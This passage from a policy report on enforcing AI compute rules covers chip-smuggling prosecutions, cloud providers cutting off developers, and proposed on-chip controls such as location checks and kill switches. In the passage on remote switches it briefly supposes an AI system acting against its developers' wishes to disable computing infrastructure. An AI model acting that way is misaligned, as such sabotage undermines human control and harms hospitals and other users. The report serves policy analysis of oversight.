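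Physical inspections did no better at first. When Super Micro audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025, its staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the staff saw non-working replicas and the real servers were already in China. They say the conspirators later used some of the same replicas in a Commerce Department inspection. Inspectors would be much harder to fool if they switched on a random sample of servers and ran a workload on them, instead of only counting them.

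### The other prosecutions

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. The indictment, as described by Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, alleges that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

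A smaller case in Houston is further along. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

| Case | Alleged or admitted value | Period of conduct | From first offence to charges or plea | Outcome by December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Megaspeed | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in about three weeks | From about October 2023 | 29 months | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, two fugitives |
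| EarthMade Computer | More than $300 million | 2023–2024 | At least 32 months | Owner charged and arrested |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | October 2024 – May 2025 | 12 months | Company and owner pleaded guilty |

Two other cases involve smaller sums. In Tampa, prosecutors say a property company that had never completed a deal bought chips for China. In the other case, three people allegedly sought chips worth millions of dollars from a Californian hardware company and planned to send them through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions before Shao's indictment. Those prosecutions had led to some guilty pleas and judgments, but also to one ruling that excluded key evidence. Taiwan has begun to prosecute too, and in August prosecutors in Keelung charged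 nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had reached China.

The public record contains more about the evidence than about what first raised suspicion. The evidence in the Super Micro case includes encrypted messages and footage from a warehouse's security cameras. Prosecutors in the Lui case have the payments and an alleged accomplice's statement to a Malaysian official about 27 servers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone traced the chips by what they were computing.

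### How many chips get through

Server prices give a rough estimate of how many chips these cases involved. The 27 servers in the Lui case cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, servers worth $510 million would contain about 14,500 chips, and servers worth $2.5 billion about 71,000. Newer servers cost more, so the true numbers are probably lower, though newer chips are also faster.

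With 14,500 chips as fast as the H100, a developer could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 200 days at 40 percent utilisation. The shipments ended in mid-May 2025, so a run started then could have finished by December, three months before the first arrests.

Court cases cover only the schemes that the authorities found. The best-known estimate of the total is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. In 2025 they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied largely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

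If the allegations are true, the bottom of that range looks too low. EarthMade's payments alone would have bought about 5,000 chips in ten months of 2024, and the Southeast Asian company bought much larger quantities in 2024 and 2025. The Financial Times found, from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illicitly in three months of 2025.

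By comparison, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024. China's lawful supply that year was mostly the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million. An H20 performs roughly a seventh as many operations per second as an H100, so 140,000 smuggled H100s would have provided about as much raw computing power for training as all the lawful H20s. However, some of the smuggled chips were older and slower, and the H20 is better at running models than its speed alone would indicate.

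Smuggling on this scale weakens the American controls without making them pointless. A Chinese developer pays more for diverted chips, cannot count on repairs, and has trouble planning a large data centre because deliveries may not arrive.

### Looser towards China, stricter towards its neighbours

American policy on lawful sales has changed direction several times. A year after the first controls of October 2022, the United States extended them to slightly slower chips. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, then agreed that summer to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

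On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government. The Justice Department announced the Houston guilty pleas, which involved H200s, on the same day. Under a January 2026 rule, the bureau would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and a seller could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sold in the United States.

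These reversals make deterrence harder. A smuggler who expects the government to permit a chip next year may think a jury will not take the offence seriously. But lawful sales also make smuggling less profitable, since fewer buyers will pay extra for a chip they can order openly. This may be the better argument for allowing the sales, but it applies only to the chips on offer, and the sales do not reduce demand for Nvidia's newest ones.

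The November 2026 rule instead tightens controls on exports to countries that chips might pass through. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also restricts overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

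Prosecutors say that Lui's shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore, and that the servers in the Thai case were to go through Thailand. A licence requirement would have let officials ask questions before the servers left, but people who forge papers for a manufacturer can also forge them for a licensing office. The five countries also don't include Japan, where Liaw allegedly looked for a substitute buyer. The bureau can designate more countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

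### Slowing the target or building up its suppliers

Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and called the controls a failure. Critics say that American companies lose the revenue that pays for their research, that Huawei gains guaranteed customers, and that China will eventually no longer need the chips the United States withholds.

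Supporters reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips, and had set targets for doing so in 2015. They also think Chinese chipmakers are short of machines rather than customers. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced equipment to China, so Huawei can't quickly turn extra orders into extra chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler has as much reason to defend the controls as Huang has to attack them. But the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

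Both sides can be right, because export controls could reduce China's supply of new computing power at first and increase it later. Suppose China could import 100 units of computing power a year and make 20, and that without controls both amounts would grow by 50 percent annually. Controls stop the imports but make domestic production double every year. China then gets less new computing power each year for a little over six years, and more after that. If controls raise domestic growth only from 50 to 60 percent, domestic production takes about 28 years to catch up with what China would have had without controls. Nobody knows the real growth rates well enough to choose between these cases. People who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a few years have good reason to care more about the early losses than the later gains.

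The objection is much weaker when the target is a single company. An AI developer in California that is cut off for breaking a safety rule cannot build its own chip industry in response. It would more likely buy chips through a front company, as the smugglers allegedly did, or rent them from someone who can still buy them.

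## Cutting off rented computing power

A developer that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them, and most frontier developers rent anyway. Cutting off rented chips works faster than banning sales, because a compute provider can lock a customer out within minutes, even in the middle of a training run. But almost no law lets an official order such a cut-off for safety reasons.

### Four roles for a compute provider

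Governments often make companies check on their customers. Banks must identify account holders and report suspicious payments, and airlines must keep passenger records and sometimes refuse boarding. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers do similar work for AI regulators. It described four roles and judged how feasible each was at the time.

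| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against skilled and persistent ones |
| Record keeper | Records which customers use how much compute | High, since billing already requires it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether they use the chips as declared | Likely for identity and for the type and size of large workloads, but not yet for details such as training data |
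| Enforcer | Restricts or ends a customer's access | High for whole accounts, but not yet possible for a single model |

The scheme covers only customers that rent enough compute to build or run frontier models, and any provider has few of them. The provider would mostly use data it already collects, such as bills and network traffic, and would report to the government only when it suspected a violation or the law required a report.

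The gap in the last row matters for enforcement because a provider can easily lock out a customer but can't identify one dangerous model among that customer's workloads without looking at code or data. Providers normally promise not to do that.

### A case, step by step

In the earlier example, a company rents 50,000 H100s for ninety days under a law that requires notice before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the law also imposes duties on the provider.

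1. Before signing the contract, the provider establishes who the customer is and who owns it.
2. The provider calculates how much training the rental would allow. At 30 percent utilisation, the chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 78, so the provider knows in advance that the customer could cross the threshold.
3. The provider asks for proof that the customer has notified the regulator, or for a declaration that it will use the chips for something else. The company declares that it will run a chatbot.
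4. After a few weeks, the provider compares the declaration with what the cluster is doing. The chips are constantly busy but exchange little data with the internet, which suggests training.
5. The provider asks for an explanation, gets a poor one and informs the regulator on day 30.
6. On day 40, after hearing from the company, the regulator orders the provider to reduce the rental to 5,000 chips until the company files its notice.
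7. If the company still refuses, the regulator orders a halt and finally the closure of the account.

By day 40, the run has used about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would reach the threshold in another 37 days with all its chips, or in about a year with a tenth of them. The reduction therefore gives the regulator most of the benefit of a halt, while the company can continue running smaller jobs.

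The third step does little by itself, because an honest chatbot company would give the same answer. The outcome therefore depends on the fourth step, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator. They also want to keep verification separate from enforcement, because a regulator may have intelligence that the provider lacks and may prefer to fine a company for a violation the provider has found.

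### From a condition to a closed account

The measures in this case differ in how quickly they work and how easily officials can undo them. The times below are rough.

| Measure | Takes effect | To reverse it | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance before access | Before the run starts | Customer supplies the proof | Time |
| Smaller allocation | Within hours | Provider restores the chips | Speed |
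| Halted workload | Within minutes | Run resumes from the last saved copy | Time, and any work since that copy |
| Closed account | Within minutes or days | Customer signs a new contract, if chips are available | Its chips, and possibly stored files |
| Ban on buying chips | Over months or years | Customer orders and installs new chips | Growth |

A short halt is cheap compared with most sanctions. At $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day, so a mistaken ten-day halt wastes $24 million in rent (S). If the feared accident would cost $1 billion (D), the rule for stop orders, q > S / (S + D), justifies the halt once the probability of danger (q) exceeds about 2.3 percent. This calculation omits the value of ten days to a developer in a close race, which could be much more than the rent.

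Closing a customer's account is hard to undo because chips are scarce and the provider will soon rent them to someone else. A regulator that is still investigating should therefore order a halt to the customer's computing and have the provider hold the chips and preserve the customer's files, which may also be evidence. The law should specify who pays for the chips while they sit idle.

These measures are also more precise than export controls because they can target a single customer or cluster without affecting the rest of a country.

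### Why the provider should not decide alone

Providers can already suspend customers who break their terms of service, and Heim and colleagues encourage them to add terms on AI safety. But they argue stopping training runs or deployments for breaking safety rules requires new public authority. The government would need to set formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, set up official channels with the providers, and settle who is responsible for what. Developers would also need a way to appeal.

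A provider that enforces strict rules on its own will lose customers to one that doesn't, but a legal order can bind every provider in the country. It can also protect a provider if a customer it cuts off sues for breach of contract.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer without being ordered to, as Amazon did with Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the next day. Amazon said that it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler couldn't moderate its site effectively. It offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere.

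Parler sued, arguing that its contract required thirty days' notice and that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, a rival network that was also an Amazon customer. On January 21 a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The contract allowed an immediate suspension, and the judge found very little evidence that Amazon had plotted with Twitter. Parler was back online with another host in mid-February, after five weeks. An AI developer would find it much harder to replace 50,000 chips in that time.

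In September 2025, Microsoft took the narrower step of disabling certain storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without looking at the unit's content, and found support for parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

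Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued, and critics among its employees considered the suspension far too little. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report in August, weeks before the suspension. A training run is harder to move than stored recordings because it needs a large cluster at the new site, but a developer can copy its model weights elsewhere in hours. A regulator that wants to preserve evidence or contain a model therefore can't give the customer weeks of warning.

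In both cases, the company wrote the rule, judged the evidence and carried out the sanction. Both decisions may have been right, but each customer could appeal only to a court, which would look mainly at the contract.

### Remote access and customer identity in law

American export law was written for goods that move, but a company can rent a chip's computing power without moving the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not treated cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore often rent the same chip abroad. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses on such rentals.

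The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for such rentals and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), and it was still waiting for a vote at the end of July. An earlier bill had stalled in the Senate.

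The act covers foreigners who use a controlled item remotely over a network. It lets the bureau decide which countries, chips and uses to restrict. The research group IAPS supports the idea, but its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). But providers have little reason to report customers they profit from.

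The bureau's November 2026 rule gets around the gap in the statute by regulating the chips data centres buy. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

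According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats compute as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to reach even the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

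Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is an indirect compute cut-off, because a data centre that keeps such a customer without a licence risks losing its own supply of chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

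None of this applies to an American developer that breaks a safety rule at home. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for identity checks, which never took effect, would have let the government order a provider to restrict an account only where foreign customers had a pattern of malicious hacking. The ownership checks in the November rule are meant to find parent companies from China and other embargoed countries.

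The president has broad emergency powers over transactions with foreigners. For domestic customers, Heim and colleagues found that the government could demand some information but had no clear means of checking compliance. An American developer that defied a safety regulator would therefore probably keep its rented chips unless a judge or the provider decided to cut off access.

### How much frontier training runs on rented chips

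Even a good law on compute providers would cover only part of frontier training. Of the five American developers that do much of this training, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google, Meta and xAI rely mainly on data centres they control.

If all five developers used equal amounts of computing power for training, 40 percent of the total would run on rented chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used twice as much as each of the others, the share would be 57 percent, and if they each used half as much, it would be 25 percent. About half is a reasonable guess. Meta also rents some capacity, which raises the figure a little. The estimate leaves out Chinese developers, which a Western regulator could hardly cut off in this way.

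Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own data centres, so that a developer can't escape them by calling its use internal. This works for record-keeping but badly for enforcement, since Google's cloud managers, for example, would have to suspend Google's own researchers. With such a company, the regulator needs to order the developer itself to stop and send inspectors to check that it obeys.

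### Providers that are also investors or rivals

The companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic are rarely neutral. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it.

A cloud provider that owns shares in a customer loses both rent and share value if it suspends that customer. A large contract can also discourage suspension, even when the provider owns no shares. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, more than five times Oracle's annual revenue at the time. Oracle would have a financial reason to hesitate before reporting a suspicion about OpenAI. Heim and colleagues think close partnerships give providers and customers unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports.

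A provider that competes with a developer it serves may instead be tempted to report that developer on weak evidence, or to slow its work too quickly "pending investigation". Parler accused Amazon of something similar but couldn't show it. The accusation will still come up whenever a provider with its own AI models suspends another developer.

Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Providers might also need a licence, or have to comply to buy advanced chips. If a provider competes with its customer, the simplest safeguard is to let the provider report what it sees but leave any suspension to the regulator. That doesn't help if a provider has invested in its customer and stays silent, so the regulator also needs usage records it can compare with other evidence.

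### Harm to other users

Halting a training run mainly hurts the developer, but closing the developer's whole account could also take down products used by hundreds of millions of people and services that hospitals and companies have built on its models. Officials know this, which makes the threat of closing an account less believable against the largest developers.

The harm can also spread across borders. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned company that refines about 8 percent of India's oil, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. India did not recognise the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

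Regulators could limit the damage from a cut-off by requiring large developers to use separate accounts to rent training clusters and the chips that serve customers. The provider could then stop the training and leave the products running. This would not help if the dangerous model were already serving customers. The provider would then have to rely on the developer to switch off that model, or identify it and switch it off itself, which Heim and colleagues thought would take further technical work.

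### Several providers and smaller rentals

A customer can avoid attention by switching providers during a training run. Suppose it rents 50,000 H100s for thirty days from each of three providers in turn, moving the saved model each time. At 30 percent utilisation, each provider sees about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the whole run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Heim and colleagues therefore advise providers to measure the rate of computation as well as the total. Any of the three rentals would cross the threshold in 77 days if it continued at the same rate, so a provider could ask for proof of compliance from the first day. Measuring the rate is less useful against a customer that splits its work among many providers at once. Any records that providers share to catch such a customer should not reveal their clients' business to other providers. A suspension would have to apply at every provider, or the customer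 would move the work elsewhere.

Rentals may also become too small to notice. Pilz, Heim and Brown report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for this about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at the same rate, a job that takes 50,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in three years.

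Cutting off rented compute is most useful between the appearance of the first model with a dangerous ability and the time when many others can afford to train one. That first model will usually come from one of the largest users. Later, a regulator would have to watch thousands of ordinary customers, many of them with providers outside its jurisdiction.

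## Controls built into the chips

A control built into a chip could stop a company from using chips it already owns, because the control keeps working whoever owns the chip. A ban on chip sales or a suspended cloud account cannot do this. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such a control might, for example, block training above a certain amount of compute while allowing other work.

Nobody can add circuits to a chip after it leaves the factory, so controls that need new circuits would cover only future chips. The millions of chips already in use could get only the controls that a software update can provide.

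The table lists the four main designs. Its last column gives their ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which sorted 20 mechanisms in April 2026 by how close they were to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.

| Design | What is sent | What is checked | If the check fails | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A random number to the chip, and its signed reply | How far away the chip could be | The regulator or exporter investigates | Near-term as software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
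| Expiring licence | A signed permit to the chip | Whether the permit is genuine and current | The chip slows down or stops | Needs research |
| Cluster limit | Identity messages between chips | Whether both chips belong to the same authorised group | The connection becomes very slow | Speculative inside chips; near-term for limits outside them |
| Approval by several parties | A description of the run to the parties, and their signatures to the chips | Whether enough parties have signed | The run does not start | Speculative |

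### Measuring distance by delay

In a location check, a server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. If the reply arrives 6 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 900 km from Singapore. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The reply time doesn't show which Malaysian city the chip is in, but it rules out Sanya and everywhere farther away.

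A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign. If congestion delayed the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 20 milliseconds, the maximum distance would be 3,000 km, which includes part of southern China. The owner can only add delay, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. A regulator should therefore accept a fast reply as evidence and follow up a slow one with another test or an inspection.

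Near a border, the server that checks a chip's location has to be close to the chip. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in about a millisecond. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years, which is roughly the price of four AI servers.

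A replica server like those that allegedly fooled Super Micro's auditors would fail this test because it has no key. The method depends on the key staying secret and on nobody relaying signals through specialised equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers such relaying a theoretical concern at large scale.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a law requiring such checks, also points to working prototypes on the H100. Neither source gives an error rate, which a regulator would need to know. If a regulator checked a million chips a month and 1 percent failed because of repairs or network faults, it would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

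Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. This shows that tracking can work when the owner wants it to, but a smuggler would try to defeat it.

### Licences that run out

An off switch that needs a remote command is easy to defeat, because the owner can disconnect the chip from the network. A chip with an expiring licence works only while the licence is valid, so a disconnected chip eventually stops by itself.

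*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control a circuit that the chip needs. A valid permit gives each block an allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use the equivalent of half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though protecting them against physical attack would probably take more. A rival design puts all the checks in one processor inside a sealed enclosure, which erases its secrets if someone opens it. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but all the chip's data would have to pass through that processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

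An allowance can also limit the total amount of computation, which a power meter cannot do reliably. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation would use up an allowance of 10²¹ operations in 29 days. If 100,000 chips each had that allowance, together they could perform at most 10²⁶ operations. But running a chatbot would use up the allowance just as training does, so a regulator would have to give a company with many users a larger allowance, which the company could then use for training.

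A regulator that refuses to renew a licence still has to wait for the current one to run out. With month-long licences, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the meantime. One-day licences would limit it to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but if the licensing system failed for more than a day, every chip that depended on it would stop.

A chip could be slowed down instead of stopped completely. Under a scheme described by the research institute RAND, it would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, and a run that normally takes 29 days would take almost eight years. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features already in their processors. Intel's product shows that chipmakers can build such locks, but Intel's customers have far less reason to break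 them than a developer whose business depends on its chips.

### Limits on linking chips

A cluster limit would let a chip communicate at full speed within an authorised group, or pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. This would hinder the constant exchange of results that frontier training depends on. One proposal would set the outside limit at less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with the up to 900 gigabytes a second that an H100 can exchange with nearby chips.

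A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a single connection would take about two seconds at the H100's full speed but more than half an hour at the limit. A pod of 256 H100s would need about three years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Unlike an expiring licence, a cluster limit could work without regular contact with a regulator, so it would create less opportunity for spying or remote shutdown. But it could also hinder climate models and other scientific simulations, which need fast connections among many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative study of which limit would stop frontier training without hindering this work. Newer training methods that need much less communication also make any limit less effective.

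### Approval by several parties

The fourth design would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or governments, had signed a digital approval. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one authorised person to open.

A chip processes only its own share of the work, so it can't easily detect whether that work is part of a large run. Approval would therefore have to build on one of the other designs. For example, chips could work freely in small pods but need signatures to form a larger cluster.

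Requiring more signatures makes a dangerous run less likely to be approved, but it also makes delays more likely. Suppose each of five parties has a 90 percent chance of answering in time. If all five must sign, a run that everyone supports has only a 59 percent chance of starting on schedule. If any three are enough, the chance is 99 percent, but three careless or corrupt parties could approve a dangerous run. Unanimity also gives each party a veto, which a government could use to hold back a rival's AI industry.

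The parties would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, and developers treat many of those details as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the information behind it, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for computations of this size.

### What has changed since 2024

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that enforcement through chips was "highly speculative" and unproven. They offered their examples as directions for research and thought such controls would still need traditional enforcement alongside them.

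The warning is now too strong for location checks, which have working prototypes, but it still applies to the other three designs. The H100 already has some of the parts those designs would need. It has a secret key fixed at manufacture, accepts only software with a valid signature, and can count its own operations. But Nvidia designed its security features to protect customers who share a cloud, not to resist an owner who attacks the chip itself.

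*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the firms had started in April 2026, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Anyone who expects the most dangerous models before then will have to rely mainly on software and the other measures.

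Protection against physical tampering does not have to be perfect, because altering tens of thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a government, and many companies would find it cheaper to comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, which inspectors could find later, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. A flaw in the chips' shared design or software is more dangerous, because one discovery could unlock every chip that has it.

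### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool can indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

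According to the investor site Parameter, customers choose whether to install the software, which estimates a chip's location from network data and gives outsiders no way to intervene. It therefore helps an honest company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler will not install it.

That may be enough for some purposes. AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software covers more than 100,000 chips and helps customers prepare for audits under the American export rule of November 2026. If that figure is right, the software covers only a small share of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. But if most honest owners used such software, inspectors could concentrate on the owners who refused.

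### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could make location checks, which are now optional, a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Semafor reported that in August it still faced opposition from the White House.

Negotiators have since put the act into the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on December 8. The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill had not become law by December 9.

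The committee's March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the mechanism need not be in the chip, because the department could choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since otherwise owners could hide the evidence. The objection is sound, but inspections are the obvious solution for secure sites with no internet connection.

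The requirement applies to chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. It would help catch smugglers but would do nothing about an American developer that ignored a safety order at home.

Industry groups dispute that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former chip designer, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

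The Center for AI Safety argues that the industry's position is circular, because trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before the law requires anyone to deploy it worldwide. A trial on a few thousand chips in several countries would be a reasonable way to resolve this, since it would measure the missing error rates.

### Who could use the switch

Remote disabling is disputed more fiercely than location checks. According to Reuters, Foster originally wanted regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill introduced in 2025 was more cautious. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill avoided mandatory kill switches, barred features that disable chips without due process and provided only for a study of slowing chips down.

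One objection is that attackers could use the same switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might disable computing infrastructure. If chips rent for $2 an hour, turning off two million of them would waste about $96 million a day, and the damage to hospitals and other users could be far greater. Designers can reduce the risk by slowing chips instead of stopping them and by letting outside experts examine the security code, but a hidden flaw might remain.

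Governments could abuse the switch too. Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, so a remote switch could give the US government power over data centres in countries that had broken no rule. Supporters propose requiring several governments to consent before anyone can disable a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no detailed design for this and rated remote disabling politically speculative and technically unready.

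Mere suspicion that a chip has a kill switch can reduce its sales. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in the United States for tracking features. It published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had one, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches and should not have any.

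China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the American proposals may have been more a pretext than the cause. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when American lawmakers moved to add three chip bills to the defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers in Europe or the Gulf have less reason to look for a pretext, so their reaction would be better evidence of lost trust.

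Supporters reply that secure chips could be easier to sell. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders that the act would make American chipmakers more competitive (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). These companies could gain business from the act, but their argument is plausible if location checks persuade officials to approve exports they would otherwise refuse.

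A foreign buyer might accept a location check that reveals only which country the chip is in, but still worry that more restrictions will follow. If the manufacturer can update the chip's software remotely, a future government could order it to add a rule that disables the chip outside approved countries. Requiring the owner's consent for updates would make a promise not to do this more convincing, but it would also let a smuggler refuse security updates.

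## Conditions that make enforcement workable

Fines, stop orders and compute cut-offs all need a regulator that has enough staff and can reach the developer, a government willing to act, and a legal basis that holds up in court. Measures based on compute also need compute to remain a good indicator of what a developer can do.

### Staff and money

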